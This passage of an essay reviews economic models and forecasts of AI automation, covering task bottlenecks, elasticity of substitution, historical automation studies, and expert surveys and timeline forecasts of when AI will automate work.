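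The effect on employment also depends on how much customers want to buy. If each worker produces ten times as much and customers buy twice as much, the firm needs a fifth of its former workforce. If customers buy ten times as much, the firm needs as many workers as before, though all of them now do the bottleneck task.

Expectations about these shares differ widely. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and employees of Anthropic, where the study was done. More than half of the employees thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. Even if AI did 80% of the work, the remaining 20% would limit the gain to fivefold. The employees know more about AI than most people, but many of them work with code, which is unusually easy to check, so their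 jobs are a poor guide to other people's.

A task that AI can usually do may still be a bottleneck if somebody has to check the result. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the firm saves very little.

### How economists model bottlenecks

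Economists often represent bottlenecks with a production function in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this one:

Y = Z [∫ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is how much that task matters, and Z covers any other source of productivity. Either machines or people can do each task. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited output of some tasks produces only limited total output. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links".

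The tenfold and twofold limits come from the extreme case where σ is close to zero. We can find the limit for other values of σ by supposing that all tasks matter equally, that workers at first divide their time evenly among them, and that machines then perform a share a of the tasks in unlimited amounts.

1. Before automation, workers do one unit of each task and total output is 1 (with Z also equal to 1).
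2. After automation, the terms for the automated tasks fall to zero, because (σ−1)/σ is negative.
3. Workers move to the remaining share, 1 − a, and do 1/(1−a) units of each of those tasks.
4. Total output is therefore (1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks automated | Limit if σ is near 0 | Limit if σ = 0.2 | Limit if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 18 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 316 | 10,000 |

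The limits depend heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate from past data. The share of tasks that AI can automate is also uncertain. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, Barnett estimated that people can do about 34% of tasks remotely, and he assumed that these largely overlap with the tasks AI can automate. If AI could do unlimited amounts of those tasks, output would rise by at most half with σ near zero, and would a little more than double with σ at 0.5.

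Jones and Tonetti also used the model to study American growth since 1950. In their January 2026 version, machines' productivity had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than people's. A firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces workers with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same, but it gains later as the machine improves faster than people do. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, essentially all productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. A later version lowers these figures to three points and 87%, but in both versions most growth came from automating more tasks rather than from better machines for tasks that were already automated.

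Jones and Tonetti forecast surprisingly modest gains from AI. In the January version, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but this raises output only 4% above the steady-growth path by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. This is true whether people keep a few tasks forever or machines eventually take over everything. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers very preliminary and say the weakest part is their estimate of past automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT.

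Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the model extends a trend in which machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, half of those tasks would still need people after 34 years, and a tenth after 114. The blog gives the elasticity as 0.2 and considers it the main cause of the slow growth, but argues that it stops mattering if AI can do the weak links too. It attributes its disagreement with Jones to different beliefs about how general AI's abilities will be.

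I think this objection identifies the model's most important assumption.

The historical rate of automation comes from machines that engineers had to design separately for each task, so a forecast based on it assumes that adapting machines to new tasks will keep taking a lot of work. If a general system could be adapted with little work, the old rate would be a poor guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, agrees that much of the gap between economists and AI researchers comes from how seriously each group takes weak links.

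### Had automation changed by 2019?

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson tested whether a new kind of automation had already begun. They used 1,505 expert ratings of how automated 832 American job types were between 1999 and 2019, and checked which features of a job predicted its rating. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together accounted for about 15% of the variation. The best 25 of 251 job features accounted for about 55%. These features included whether equipment sets the pace of work and how important it is to repeat the same tasks, both familiar signs that a job suits ordinary machines.

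Scholl and Hanson found that the best predictors of automation didn't change over the twenty years they studied, as they should have if AI had begun to automate different kinds of work. Jobs became more automated because the jobs themselves changed in ways that suited automation. Increases in automation didn't predict changes in pay or employment.

This is good evidence that no automation revolution had happened by 2019, when many people were already predicting one. But it doesn't help much in deciding which view of competence is right. In Barnett's second case, companies automate nothing until they have spent almost the whole $1 trillion, so the years before a general system look ordinary. The data also end three years before ChatGPT.

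Later studies use employment records rather than the same ratings, and their results are mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. One found that the mix of American occupations had remained broadly stable. Another found that young Danish workers in exposed jobs had fared worse, as young Americans had, but that this was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Repeating Scholl and Hanson's test with recent ratings would show more directly whether jobs such as writing and programming, where no machine sets the pace, are now being automated.

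### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts' surveys ask some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and ask others when every occupation will be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the next survey, published in September 2026, moved these dates to 2042 and 2098. That survey's 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were nearly two years old at publication. The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

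The 56-year gap between the two dates is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap in the 2023 survey by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts defined full automation as the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply, and told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

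A more likely explanation is that the two questions lead people to imagine different things. The researchers asked about occupations began by giving dates for particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and for one they expected to be among the last automated. This encourages people to think about the details of each job, as the specialised view does. The question about every task encourages them to imagine one very capable machine. Researchers' answers can therefore seem to support either view, depending on the question.

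### Forecasters and economists

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

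Even AI that met this definition might not replace many professionals, because it could leave 10% of their tasks undone and cost five times as much as they do. But the definition requires success in *every* such occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one. Someone who thinks each occupation must be automated separately should therefore give a much later date than someone who expects a general system to master all of them. The experts may also have been too cautious about the near future. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete programming tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

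Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance that AI would make at least moderate progress by 2030. Moderate progress, as described in the survey, included AI being able to do almost any five-day freelance programming job. Yet the median respondent in each group expected economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

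The survey also asked what would happen if, by 2030, AI could do most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. In that case, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. They expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and attributed about half of the fall, or around ten million jobs, to AI. These changes are small if machines could do most work at least as well and as cheaply as people for twenty years. The forecasts make sense only if the remaining tasks are serious bottlenecks, if firms adopt AI slowly, or if people find a great deal of new work.

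Karger and colleagues' survey found that experts disagree about growth and employment mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, not because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead traces many disagreements among economists to whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people. Both explanations can be right, because the survey's fastest scenario covers only *most* tasks, and two economists who accept it can still disagree about whether the rest will need people for long.

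### A forecast that automates AI research first

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. One of its methods relies on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was then 2, that it would need to reach 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months.

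1. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19.
2. This takes about 4.25 doublings, because 2^4.25 is about 19.
3. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

An uplift of only 1.2 in August would move the date to May 2029, and a doubling time of ten months would move it to early 2030. The method therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that the group estimated partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Combining several methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029 and Eli Lifland gave January 2030.

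In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. They changed their minds in November, after the research organisation METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

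Outsiders can't check the evidence that most influenced this change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and the company then redacted the most important data. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real work. He says that inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts imply.

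Even if AI does take over AI research, the forecast for other white-collar work holds only if automated researchers can build systems competent in law, accounting and management within months. This is plausible if one better learning method is enough for all of them. If each occupation needs its own modules, automated researchers could still build them much faster than people can, so the specialised view doesn't rule out rapid automation. But the researchers would still need time to observe things like a hospital's unwritten habits, and tests on patients would take as long as before.

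### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will change the economy gradually. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. In their main historical example, factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

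Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods have become more general, so that each new application takes less effort. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on the specialised view of competence. In terms of the cost model, they expect much of the adaptation cost to arise outside the AI system, as firms redesign work, satisfy regulators and learn where a product fails. They also expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, which would make supervision a bottleneck task.

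The AI Futures Project replied that AI is already spreading unusually fast, because people can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to reorganise. A system that could do everything a remote employee does would also fit into firms' existing roles, and could help firms adopt it. AI companies could use it to speed up their own research long before hospitals or law firms adopted it.

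The comparison with electricity is weak for work people already do on a computer, because a firm can replace one model with a better one overnight. It is stronger where mistakes are dangerous or somebody has to take legal responsibility. How quickly people start using a tool is a poor measure of automation, since an office can give everyone a chatbot within a week and still have people do every job.

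In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology only until it reached what they called strong AGI, but they disagreed about how soon that would happen. Slow adoption of today's systems is therefore compatible with both positions. More useful evidence would be how long firms take to hand over a whole job once AI can do every part of it reliably.
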